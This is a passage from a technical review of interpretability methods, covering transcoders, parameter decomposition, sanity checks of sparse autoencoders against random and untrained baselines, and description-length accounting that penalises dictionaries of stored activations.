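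They also compared explanations of how Gemma-2-2B continues the MIT software licence, in which the word "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The per-layer transcoders had latents for lists of present-tense verbs. These activated on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect in an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these latents in the cross-layer transcoder, whose explanation looked like pure memorisation. In the per-layer explanation, much of the prediction came from general grammar, and memorisation supplied a correction.

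The steering results are good evidence that the verb latents affect the model. The researchers acknowledge that these results don't establish which explanation of the licence text is right, because the model might actually use a shallow lookup there. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma also came from different sources, so differences in training might explain part of the disagreement.

One commenter wanted a clearer failure in the toy model. The commenter cared about faithfulness only if the wrong explanation led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1 as a simple test. One of the researchers agreed that the test was worth trying but thought faithfulness required more than correct predictions, since two different methods of multiplication, for example, can always give the same answer.

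A one-step table can be hard to detect from its outputs. For example, a table could have four latents, one for each combination that makes the expression true, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). Their sum equals the network's final answer for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions. The two differ only outside that range, such as at a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, where the network outputs 1 and the table outputs 0. The trained transcoder had different latents and might fail at less extreme inputs. Interventions distinguish the table from the network more directly. Blocking the connection between the two layers stops the real network from computing the answer, but the transcoder's explanation has no such connection to block.

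Another commenter asked whether the shortcut mattered, since a single layer can represent this function faithfully. The reply was that although a one-layer version can match every output, it cannot be faithful to a network that computes the function in two steps.

The researchers thought the most promising remedy was to penalise the output vectors for each layer separately, so that the penalty for writing to N layers would be N times as large. A commenter who had tried a similar penalty on Qwen 3 models saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. Limiting each latent to the next few layers would rule out the longest shortcuts, but a latent could still skip steps within its range.

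### One weight component per example

Parameter decomposition aims to write a network's weights, rather than its activations, as a sum of components that each carry out one part of the computation. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). To find the shortest description of the mechanisms a network uses on each input, APD requires that the components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible are needed for any input, and that each is simple. A component is simple if its matrices have low rank, meaning they act on few directions.

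The requirement that components add up to the weights is meant to prevent splitting. A transcoder can always add narrower latents to become sparser, but Braun and colleagues argue that extra weight components would spoil the sum. Their appendix shows that this is not enough. Suppose the first C − 1 components are unrelated to the network's real mechanisms, but each gives the right outputs for one kind of task. The last component can then make up the difference:

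P_C = θ − (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_{C−1})

Here θ is the full set of weights. The components add up perfectly, and each input needs only one of them.

The same construction works with one component per training example. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the component for an example x can be

(Wx)xᵀ / ‖x‖²

This matrix gives the right output for x and has rank one, the lowest possible. The leftover component may be very complicated, but APD's simplicity penalty applies only to active components, and the leftover never needs to be active. The construction appears to meet all three requirements, although it only stores each example with its answer.

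Braun and colleagues rule out such cases with a stricter definition of inactive components. Removing them fully or partly, in any combination, should not change the output. The leftover fails this test because it has to cancel the other components' effects.

The coloured shapes show how large the error can be. Suppose the layer passes each activation through unchanged, so W is the identity matrix, and each of the 1,000 inputs has its own component. For the large red circle, that component alone gives the right output. If the other 999 are also turned on but the leftover is omitted, the component for every input that shares an attribute with the large red circle adds something to the output. The output is then 40 times the correct value in the directions for "large", "red" and "circle", and has a spurious value of 6.7 in each of the other 27 directions. By contrast, 30 components, one for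 each attribute, pass the test, since the component for "blue", for example, has no effect on a red circle whether it is on or off.

The test depends on overlap between examples. If the data contained only ten of the shapes and no two shared an attribute, their activations would be perpendicular, and a dictionary with one component per example would pass the test. Colour, shape and size would always vary together, so there would be no basis in the data for separating them.

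Checking every combination of removals is not feasible, so APD uses gradients to estimate each component's influence on the output. It then keeps the k most influential components and trains them to reproduce the network's output by themselves. In the coloured shapes example, the leftover would have by far the largest estimated influence, so APD would select it and get the wrong output. Gradient estimates are less reliable in networks with strong nonlinearities.

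Braun and colleagues tested APD on small artificial networks with known mechanisms. One network computes 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and APD found a component for each function. They removed half of the components at random. The output changed little if the component for the active input remained, but a lot if it was removed. However, some components also carried part of another function, so removing them caused errors on inputs that used that other function.

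### Testing components by switching on the rest

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps APD's three requirements but replaces its selection step with a more direct test. A small network learns to predict each component's importance for each input, from 0 to 1. Training then removes a random amount of each unimportant component and checks whether the output stays the same.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended this into adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Each component is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. If a component's importance is g, training can multiply it by any number between g and 1, so a component with importance 1 stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be set to any strength from 0 to 1. VPD trains the components to preserve the network's output under random strengths and under the most damaging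 combination of strengths it can find.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a hypothetical example of memorisation in which a mechanism that needs two components is split into many. Each component aligns with a different training activation, and only one is marked important at a time. The reconstruction would be good if the unimportant components were always off, but training switches many of them partly on, which makes the output too large and points it in the wrong direction.

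This protection is essential because another part of VPD's loss pushes towards narrow components. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequently used components after seeing some that served two unrelated purposes. In the simplest case, a component that is fully important on n inputs in a batch contributes

n log₂(1 + n)

The frequency penalty is therefore about 9,970 for one component used on 1,000 inputs, about 8,970 for two components used on 500 inputs each, and only 1,000 for a thousand components used once each. It would favour one component per example if the split components still worked when switched on together.

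In practice, VPD did not behave like a lookup table. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and varied the number of available components from half to four times the number in their main experiment. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. They report the same pattern for every model they have decomposed with VPD or its predecessor, including a smaller language model and several artificial networks. In transcoders for the four-layer model, by contrast, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

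A steady count is good evidence against unlimited splitting, because a method that memorised examples should use any extra components it has. It doesn't show that each component in use is a real mechanism. The decomposition also loses much of the model's ability. When only the components marked as important were switched on, the model predicted text about as well as it had after 12% of its original training.

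The components also fall short of the strict requirement that any combination of removals leave the output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predicted probabilities moved from the original under increasingly thorough searches for damaging combinations:

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
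| 320 | 40.2 |

A KL divergence of zero would mean identical predictions. The researchers call the components "somewhat robust" at 20 steps, but at 160 the components are not robust at all. The researchers don't consider complete robustness desirable, so they accept some failure under extreme searches. But the argument that VPD cannot memorise examples assumes that unimportant components can be switched on in any combination, which holds for the trained components only under weak searches. For now, the steady number of components in use is stronger evidence than this argument.

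## Random dictionaries and untrained networks

Unlike a dictionary of stored activations, a dictionary of random directions contains no information about the data or the network, so its scores must come from something else. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so the scores of an SAE trained on it can't reflect learned features. Researchers have used both as controls, and their scores on the usual metrics were often close to those of ordinary SAEs.

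### Recovering known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features and built each activation by adding about 20 of them at slightly varying strengths. Their SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was at least 0.8. Such a match would almost never happen by chance, since the closest of 3,200 random directions typically has a similarity of about 0.36 to a given feature.

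The study compared TopK SAEs with three other types. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold. Matryoshka SAEs have nested dictionaries, and each smaller one must reconstruct the activation on its own.

| SAE type | Recovered, all features equally common | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
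|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

In the long-tailed setting, the most common features appeared on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on one in 300,000. The three weaker types explained about 71% of the variance in this setting, and almost all the features they recovered were common ones. When all features were equally common, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 67% of the variance and each recovered three of the 3,200 features.

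The SAEs' score of 67% is little better than a dictionary chosen without using the features would achieve. On Gaussian data with equal variance in 100 dimensions, a dictionary of coordinate directions, like the one compared with k-means earlier, would explain 65% of the variance with 20 active latents. The artificial activations resemble such data because each is a sum of many random directions.

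The long-tailed result may be less serious if the SAEs recovered the most common features. In that case, the 9% of features that BatchTopK recovered account for about 60% of all feature occurrences, and the 43% that TopK recovered account for almost 99%. An SAE could then explain much of the variance by learning a small share of the features correctly.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that the reconstruction objective is at fault, because it rewards any sparse code that rebuilds the input. But TopK trains on reconstruction error alone, and it recovered nearly every feature when all features were equally common. So the way the other types select latents, or the settings used to train them, must also matter. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's simpler selection is more stable on this data, but they doubt that it would do as well on language models.

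*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger artificial test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and correlations and hierarchies among them. Neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, compared with 0.36 in the smaller test. The paper estimates that a billion features in Gemma-2-2B would be about as crowded. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on this benchmark at k = 20, and the types ranked in the same order on explained variance as on average match to the true features. TopK was first, with 90% and 0.64, and Matryoshka was last, with 77% and 0.31.

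Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the reverse for Matryoshka SAEs, which recovered features best despite poor reconstruction. The two groups used different settings and measures of recovery, so the ranking of SAE types seems to depend on these choices. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tested SAEs that select latents by matching pursuit. These SAEs reconstructed well by exploiting interference between features, without learning the features themselves.

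Even a good match in direction can overstate recovery. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) checked whether matched latents fire when their feature is present. In a well-trained SAE, 9% of the features with a match of at least 0.90 had a latent that never fired when the feature was present. In a deliberately degraded SAE, the share reached 77%.

### Freezing part of an SAE

To test SAEs on language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that could learn less. They used three baselines:

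- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, and only the encoder learns.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust each direction, but its cosine similarity with the random starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can change only the thresholds at which latents fire and the directions they add to the output.

All versions were trained on 500 million tokens, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama.

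The probing test trains a classifier for a concept, such as a person's profession, on the one or five latents that best separate positive examples from negative ones. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the latent values for one word with those for another. After a successful edit from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as its language. The score averages how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

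These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Model and version | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 12: fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama, layer 16: fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
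| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) at layer 12 of Gemma. No single baseline achieved all three scores. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability and editing scores but scored 0.66 on probing. The frozen decoder produced the probing score but scored only 0.55 on editing. A summary posted with the paper attributes all three results to components that were "never trained", which is wrong for the soft-frozen decoder.

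The probing match also depends on using a single latent. Chanin repeated the test on one fixed SAE for the same layer of Gemma and found that a difference below 0.035 between two single runs could be noise. The reported gap of 0.03 is within that range. With five latents, the threshold falls to 0.012, and the trained SAE leads the frozen decoder by 0.05 and the soft-frozen decoder by 0.13. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge these wider gaps and suggest that learned latents complement one another better.

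On Llama, the editing test barely separates trained SAEs from baselines. An edit that changes nothing scores 0.5, the average of full marks for preserving the other attributes and zero for changing the intended one. The fully trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.527, while a JumpReLU baseline with a frozen decoder scored 0.485 even though it collapsed during training and explained none of the variance. Scores at layer 19 of Gemma are also close to 0.5. Only at Gemma's layer 12 are scores far enough from 0.5 to allow a comparison, and there both fully frozen baselines did clearly worse than the trained SAE.

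### What the baselines can still learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the most successful baseline, but also the least random. A direction of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point w has the form

0.8w + 0.6u

where u is any direction of length one perpendicular to w. The learned part u makes up 0.6² = 36% of the squared length. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular to any given feature, so training can point u nearly straight at the feature.

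Latents can also share a learned part. If m latents have the same u and unrelated starting directions, their sum has a cosine similarity with u of about

0.6m / √(0.36m² + 0.64m)

The cosine similarity between a feature and the sum of the latents that represent it is 0.6 for one latent, 0.83 for four and 0.92 for ten, because the learned parts add up while the random parts largely cancel. A soft-frozen dictionary can therefore represent a feature accurately, but it needs more latents to do so.

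Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is below 10⁻³¹⁵. The calculation correctly rules out a single latent with a similarity of 0.8, but it doesn't rule out weaker alignment or groups of latents. Weaker alignment can matter a great deal, as it did in the first-letter experiments, where the "short" latent had a similarity of only 0.12.

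Evidence from SAE training supports using this baseline. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with a final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions had moved little. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign of "lazy training", in which small adjustments to random components account for most of the SAE's performance. The fast early rise in explained variance supports this interpretation for reconstruction, but the encoder was learning throughout training.

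The encoder also explains much of the baselines' success on other scores. Interpretability and probing scores depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder controls. Freezing the decoder restricts the encoder only indirectly, so good scores with a frozen decoder don't show that random activation patterns are interpretable.

The frozen encoder is the better test of that claim, and its results were weaker. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Its single-latent probing score on layer 12 was 0.64, or 0.14 above guessing, while the trained SAE scored 0.22 above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such scores to a few of the tens of thousands of latents matching a concept by chance. But in 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of only about 0.09 with any given direction. Chance matches are more plausible if the activations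 vary mainly in a few directions, as Delisle and Tan found in several models.

Even the fully frozen decoder used some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues tried drawing its directions uniformly and drawing them to match the covariance of the activations. They used the covariance-matched directions in their main comparisons because these worked better, raising explained variance on layer 12 from 0.43 to 0.57.

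### SAEs on untrained networks

Another control trains the SAE as usual, but on a randomized network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three random versions: the model at the start of training, a version with every weight matrix replaced by Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, and a version with the same replacement except that it kept the trained token embeddings.

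As a control, they also fed noise to the trained model, giving each token a new random embedding every time it occurred.

In Heap and colleagues' version of the interpretability score, the judge decides whether highlighted words in a passage activate the latent. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control was near chance. The random versions also tended to be closer to the trained model in explained variance than the noise control was. Heap and colleagues found similar results when they trained SAEs on ten times as many tokens.

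Loss recovered is not useful in this comparison, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction.

Heap and colleagues expected the latents themselves to differ, and measured how strongly each one depended on particular tokens. For a latent's strongest examples, let p(t) be token t's share of the total activation. The entropy of these shares is

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

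A latent that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, so latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens. In the random models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a latent that responds to a single word is easy to describe and judge.

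But high entropy alone doesn't show that a latent is abstract. The latents in the noise control had consistently high entropy because they had no stable tokens to respond to, and their descriptions were almost useless. Entropy is informative only when there is also evidence that the latent follows some describable pattern. Heap and colleagues therefore present entropy as a preliminary measure, not a direct test of abstraction.

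### Why random networks give interpretable latents

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the input is already in superposition and a random network preserves it. Suppose an input is a sum of a few features plus a little noise:

x = Dz + ε

where z is sparse and D contains the feature directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

Changing the directions leaves the sparse code z the same. An SAE can therefore in principle find the same features as before, although the network has done nothing useful with them. Heap and colleagues show in a small example that this structure can also persist through a random network with ReLU layers.

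The other explanation is that random networks make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues passed superposed data and plain Gaussian data through a random two-layer network. Before the data went through the network, SAEs described the superposed data much more sparsely than the Gaussian data at the same accuracy. Afterwards, the difference was small. Passing GloVe word vectors, an older kind of word embedding, through such a network also made them easier to describe sparsely. Heap and colleagues leave open which explanation matters more in transformers.

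The noise control suggests that the input plays an important role. A random transformer still gives each token a consistent starting vector and carries it forward through the residual stream, so an SAE can learn the token latents described earlier. In the control, tokens no longer had consistent vectors, and interpretability fell to near chance even though the network's weights were fully trained. But the noise also left the trained network no meaningful text to process, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of token identity.

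Earlier work found clearer differences between trained and random networks. According to Heap and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is a special case because its concepts are often rare and tied to particular words. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare or easy to spot in the input.

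Bricken and colleagues likewise found that interpretability scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. This fits the results for the smallest Pythia models, whose random versions also scored relatively low. The gap may have narrowed in larger models partly because their dictionaries were wider. Heap and colleagues used 64 latents per activation dimension, which gives 32,768 latents for the smallest model and 262,144 for the largest. Pythia's vocabulary has roughly 50,000 tokens, so only the wider dictionary could have a separate latent for each token.

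### Where trained dictionaries do better

When a random baseline ties with a trained SAE, the score does not reflect whatever training added. The trained SAE may still have learned something, as the entropy results show. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim that SAEs capture nothing beyond what random transformers contain. Korznikov and colleagues originally concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* listed for ICML 2026 replaces this with the narrower conclusion that current metrics cannot certify that features are meaningful.

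A more demanding task can separate trained dictionaries from random ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) describes using SAE latents to match corresponding terms, including medical terms and terms in different languages, with rare latents given more weight. The control replaced the trained encoder with a random one that had the same number of latents (131,072) and the same average L0. On the biomedical tasks, the trained SAE scored 0.10–0.13 higher in mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the correct match always comes first. The random encoder also did worse than the original activations on every task, so width and sparsity alone did not produce the SAE's advantage.

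That control was also imperfectly matched, because it used one threshold for all latents while the SAE had a separate threshold for each. As a result, the random code typically had only 50 active latents, although its average was about 128, and 11% of its latents never fired in a calibration sample. Some of the SAE's lead could come from its better thresholds.

An unmatched control can mislead much more. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimates how many of an SAE's latents appreciably affect the model's output. The trained SAE had 328. Replacing its decoder with random directions reduced the count to 225. Replacing its encoder with a random one made nearly all of the roughly 16,000 latents active, which raised the count to 3,040 and made the random encoder look nine times better than the trained one.

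## How to count description length so that stored data is not free

A random number generator can rebuild a random dictionary from a seed of a few dozen bits, while a dictionary of stored activations takes as many bits as the data it copies. Description length can reflect this difference only if it includes the bits for the dictionary.

Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best model of some data is the one that allows the shortest complete description of them. The simplest such description is a two-part code, which gives the model and then the data with the model's help:

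L(data) = L(model) + L(data | model)

A more detailed model takes more bits to describe but reduces the bits needed to describe the data given the model. A model that copies the data reduces those bits to almost zero, but it is as long as the data, so the total description is no shorter than the data.

Researchers also have to decide what data to describe. SAEs describe activations, while VPD describes the parameters that matter for each input. Bushnaq and colleagues ultimately want a short description of the computation, and they regard both as stand-ins for it. The counts below are for activations.

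### What a full count includes

Suppose someone wants to send a set of activations with d dimensions, using a dictionary of D directions. The complete message has four parts:

| Part of the message | Bits | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active | At most log₂ D per active latent | Extra width costs nothing |
| Their values | B per active latent, at a stated precision | Values can carry unlimited detail |
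| The dictionary | D × d numbers at a stated precision, sent once | Stored data are free |
| The remaining error | Enough to bring the reconstruction within a fixed tolerance | A poor reconstruction passes for a short description |

K-means shows why the remaining error matters. In the informal GPT-2 experiment described earlier, 3,072 centroids explained about 87% of the variance, and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%. A cluster label takes only 11.6 bits. Reducing the unexplained share from 13% to 5% takes more. If the errors are Gaussian and spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, which is the most expensive case, the correction needs

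(768/2) log₂(13/5) ≈ 529 bits

The k-means total is then about 541 bits. If the SAE had 25,000 latents and 7-bit values, its 32 active latents would take about 690 bits. The k-means message is still shorter, but by about a fifth instead of a factor of 60, and almost all of it consists of corrections that nobody has interpreted.

A fixed tolerance makes such comparisons possible. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) explains why interpretability can use one. In ordinary statistics the data are noisy, and minimising the sum of the two parts of the description length determines how much of the data a model should explain. A trained network involves no such uncertainty because researchers can inspect it completely, so they can set a required level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it.

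How the activations are used can determine the required level. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) rounded the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, more and more coarsely and gave them to fixed linear probes. Performance on image classification and segmentation barely fell until the rounded activations explained less than about 80% of the original variance. Depth estimation needed about 90% to keep 95% of its accuracy.

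Fel and colleagues then counted all four terms of the description length to compare ordinary SAEs with dictionaries whose directions come in blocks, where all the directions in a block are active together. Explained variance rose whenever they made the dictionary wider, made the blocks larger or let more blocks be active, so it could not settle the comparison. Description length was lowest at two to four directions per block. Much of the saving comes from identifying active directions by block. Specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 48 directions one by one out of 24,576 would take about 497 bits.

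### Earlier bit counts for image patches

Ramírez and Sapiro's *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) extended their *Sparse coding and dictionary learning based on the MDL principle* (2010) and applied a similar count to small patches of natural images. They wanted to choose the dictionary size and the number of active entries by minimizing the total description length, whereas other methods required users to choose both by hand.

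For a patch y, a dictionary D, coefficients a and an error e, their total is

L(e | a, D) + L(a | D) + L(D)

They send the number of active coefficients, k, which takes log₂ p bits for a dictionary with p entries. Identifying the k active entries takes another log₂ (p choose k) bits. Each active coefficient also needs a bit for its sign and some bits for its size. For patches of 8 × 8 pixels, they found no practical advantage in rounding coefficients to steps smaller than 16. They round the error to the precision of the image, so the receiver recovers the patch exactly.

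The dictionary's description length depends on its content as well as its size. Ramírez and Sapiro predict each pixel of an entry from neighbouring pixels and encode only the difference, so a smooth entry takes fewer bits than a noisy one. They round these numbers to steps of 1/√n, where n is the number of patches, which adds ½ log₂ n bits for each number in the dictionary. Finer steps would waste bits because n samples usually determine a parameter only to within about 1/√n.

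*From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (2026) gives the same leading term for the description length of regular statistical models, (k/2) log₂ N bits for k parameters and N observations, but cautions that it does not hold for arbitrary neural network training. The formula is especially unsuitable for a stored activation, because only one observation determines its numbers. The error tolerance has to set their precision instead.

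Ramírez and Sapiro apply a basic sanity check to their codes, which is that the complete description should be shorter than the raw data.

### MDL-SAE and the handwritten digits

Ayonrinde and colleagues adapted MDL to SAEs in a method called MDL-SAE. If L0 latents out of D are active and each value takes B bits, the description of one activation takes at most

L0(B + log₂ D)

Using fewer active latents (a lower L0) shortens the description, but reaching the same accuracy then usually requires a wider dictionary, so identifying each active latent takes more bits. The shortest description should therefore lie between a narrow dense dictionary and a wide sparse one.

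The bound is loose because it includes bits for the order of the latents, which the receiver doesn't need. Identifying 65 latents out of 25,000 one at a time takes 950 bits, while identifying the set as a whole takes about 647.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use a more exact count, based on entropy. The entropy of a latent's values is the average number of bits needed to send one with the best code for their distribution. They calculate each latent's entropy separately and add the results, because people usually interpret latents one at a time. A code that used the relationships between latents could be shorter. Under their condition of "independent additivity", understanding each latent alone should be enough to understand several together.

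Their procedure for choosing an SAE has five steps:

1. Set a tolerance for the reconstruction error, or for the damage to the model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the activation.
2. Train SAEs with different widths and sparsities that meet the tolerance.
3. Round the latent values as coarsely as the tolerance allows.
4. Calculate the entropy of the rounded values and add it up over all latents.
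5. Choose the SAE with the smallest total.

They tried the procedure on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, by training SAEs directly on the images. All the SAEs they compared had about the same error on test images, but their latents fell into three regimes:

- Narrow SAEs with many active latents learned small fragments of digits, or dense patterns like those from PCA. The values of the active latents took most of the bits.
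- Wide SAEs with few active latents learned patterns close to whole digits. Identifying the active latents took many bits because these dictionaries were so much wider.
- The SAE with the shortest description lay between them and learned longer strokes that several digits could share.

Makhzani and Frey saw a similar progression as they lowered k. The MNIST result is encouraging because description length picked out the reusable parts without labels. But it is a small case study, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the three regimes by looking at the latents.

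The procedure leaves out the bits needed to store the dictionary, which matter at this scale. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so a direction stored at five bits per pixel takes 3,920 bits. A dictionary of 1,000 latents, spread over 60,000 training images, adds about 65 bits per image. That is about as much as four active latents would take, at five bits for each value and ten to identify the latent. Including the dictionary would therefore favour narrower SAEs than the published count does.

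The count alone also would not rule out a full copy of the training set. With 60,000 stored images, each training image needs only one active latent, which takes about 21 bits under the upper bound, compared with 23 for an SAE with two active latents out of 100. The copy fails in this experiment because the tolerance applies to test images, and a stored digit is rarely close enough to a new one. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend using test error for small datasets, and they had to stop training their widest SAEs early to prevent overfitting.

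### Checking the GPT-2 example

Ayonrinde and colleagues also use GPT-2 to show that SAEs have shorter descriptions than denser or sparser alternatives. They use Bloom's public SAE for layer 8, with 65 active latents out of about 25,000. The dense alternative sends all 768 numbers in the activation. The sparse alternative is a one-hot code, here a lookup table with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. All three use 7 bits per number.

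| Description | Calculation | Bits per token | Published figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 65 × (7 + log₂ 25,000) | 1,405 | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 | 5,376 |
| One-hot code | 7 + 128 × log₂ 50,257 | 2,006 | 13,993 |

The published figure for the one-hot code, 13,993 bits, is wrong. Identifying one of the 50,257¹²⁸ entries takes about 1,999 bits, and the value takes another 7. The formula adds these two numbers, but the published figure is their product. The error appears in both the forum post and the updated paper.

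The SAE still has the shortest description after the correction, but the example is much weaker. The one-hot code now takes fewer bits than the raw activation, whereas before it seemed to take more than twice as many. It is also only 601 bits longer than the SAE's description. The SAE explains just 93% of the variance while the alternatives are lossless, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. By the Gaussian formula used for k-means, another 601 bits might raise the SAE's explained variance only to 97.6%. If the reconstruction had to be more accurate than that, the one-hot code could be shorter.

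A better index would make the one-hot code shorter than the SAE's even without a stricter tolerance. The activation at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so early positions need much shorter indices. If the receiver knows the position, the index takes 1,007 bits on average over the 128 positions, and the 7 bits for the value bring the total to 1,014. The SAE needs 1,405 bits under the upper bound and about 1,102 with the shorter code for sets of latents.

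Counting only the latents does not rule out the lookup table. The table is absurd because its dictionary is so large, and the published comparison does not count the dictionary's size.

### The dictionary decides the matter

Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of the description length because a sender transmits it only once. With enough activations, it adds close to zero bits per activation. This approximation is reasonable for an SAE of fixed width, but a dictionary of stored activations grows with the data.

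Suppose someone wants to send 300 million GPT-2 activations. Storing each one as its own dictionary entry reduces its code to an index of about 28 bits, because the coefficient is always 1. But each entry takes 5,376 bits, the same as each direction in the SAE's dictionary.

| Description | Code per token | Dictionary per token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with 25,000 latents | 1,405 | 0.45 | 1,405 |
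| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| 300 million stored activations | 28 | 5,376 | 5,404 |

The stored copy appears to be 50 times shorter than the SAE's description if we don't count the dictionary. Counting the dictionary makes the copy longer than the raw activations, so it fails Ramírez and Sapiro's sanity check. More data would not help, because every new activation would add another 5,376 bits.

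The result does not depend on the exact precision. Ramírez and Sapiro's rule would use about 14 bits instead of 7 for each number in the SAE's dictionary, which would raise its description length to 0.9 bits per token. The remaining error does not change the result either, unless the tolerance is very strict, because corrections could add about 4,000 bits before the SAE's description became as long as the copy.

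Storing examples can still produce a short description if each one is useful for several activations. If one stored vector could represent r activations within the tolerance, the cost per token would be about

28 + 5,376/r

This falls below the SAE's 1,405 bits once r reaches about four. A full count therefore penalises storing data without reusing it, but methods such as ITDA that combine stored activations to describe new ones can still score well.

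### The coloured shapes in bits

The coloured shapes show that how latents are counted also matters. Suppose their activations have 100 dimensions and each number takes 7 bits, so a direction takes 700 bits. The factored dictionary has 30 directions, which take 21,000 bits. The lookup table has 970 more directions, which add 679,000 bits. The table's total description is shorter only if its savings per input add up to more than 679,000 bits.

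| Way of counting latents | Factored, bits per input | Table, bits per input | Table is shorter overall after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound, L0(7 + log₂ D) | 35.7 | 17.0 | 36,000 samples |
| Separate entropies | 14.1 | 11.4 | 255,000 samples |
| Joint code | 9.97 | 9.97 | Never |

The upper bound favours the table most because it counts 7 bits for the value of each active latent, and the factored dictionary has three active latents while the table has one. It counts these bits even though the value is always 1 in this example.

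Computing the entropy of each latent separately avoids that waste. Each factored latent is active on 10% of inputs, so its state has an entropy of 0.469 bits, and 30 of them take 14.1 bits. Each table latent is active on 0.1% of inputs, so its state has an entropy of 0.0114 bits, and 1,000 of them take 11.4 bits.

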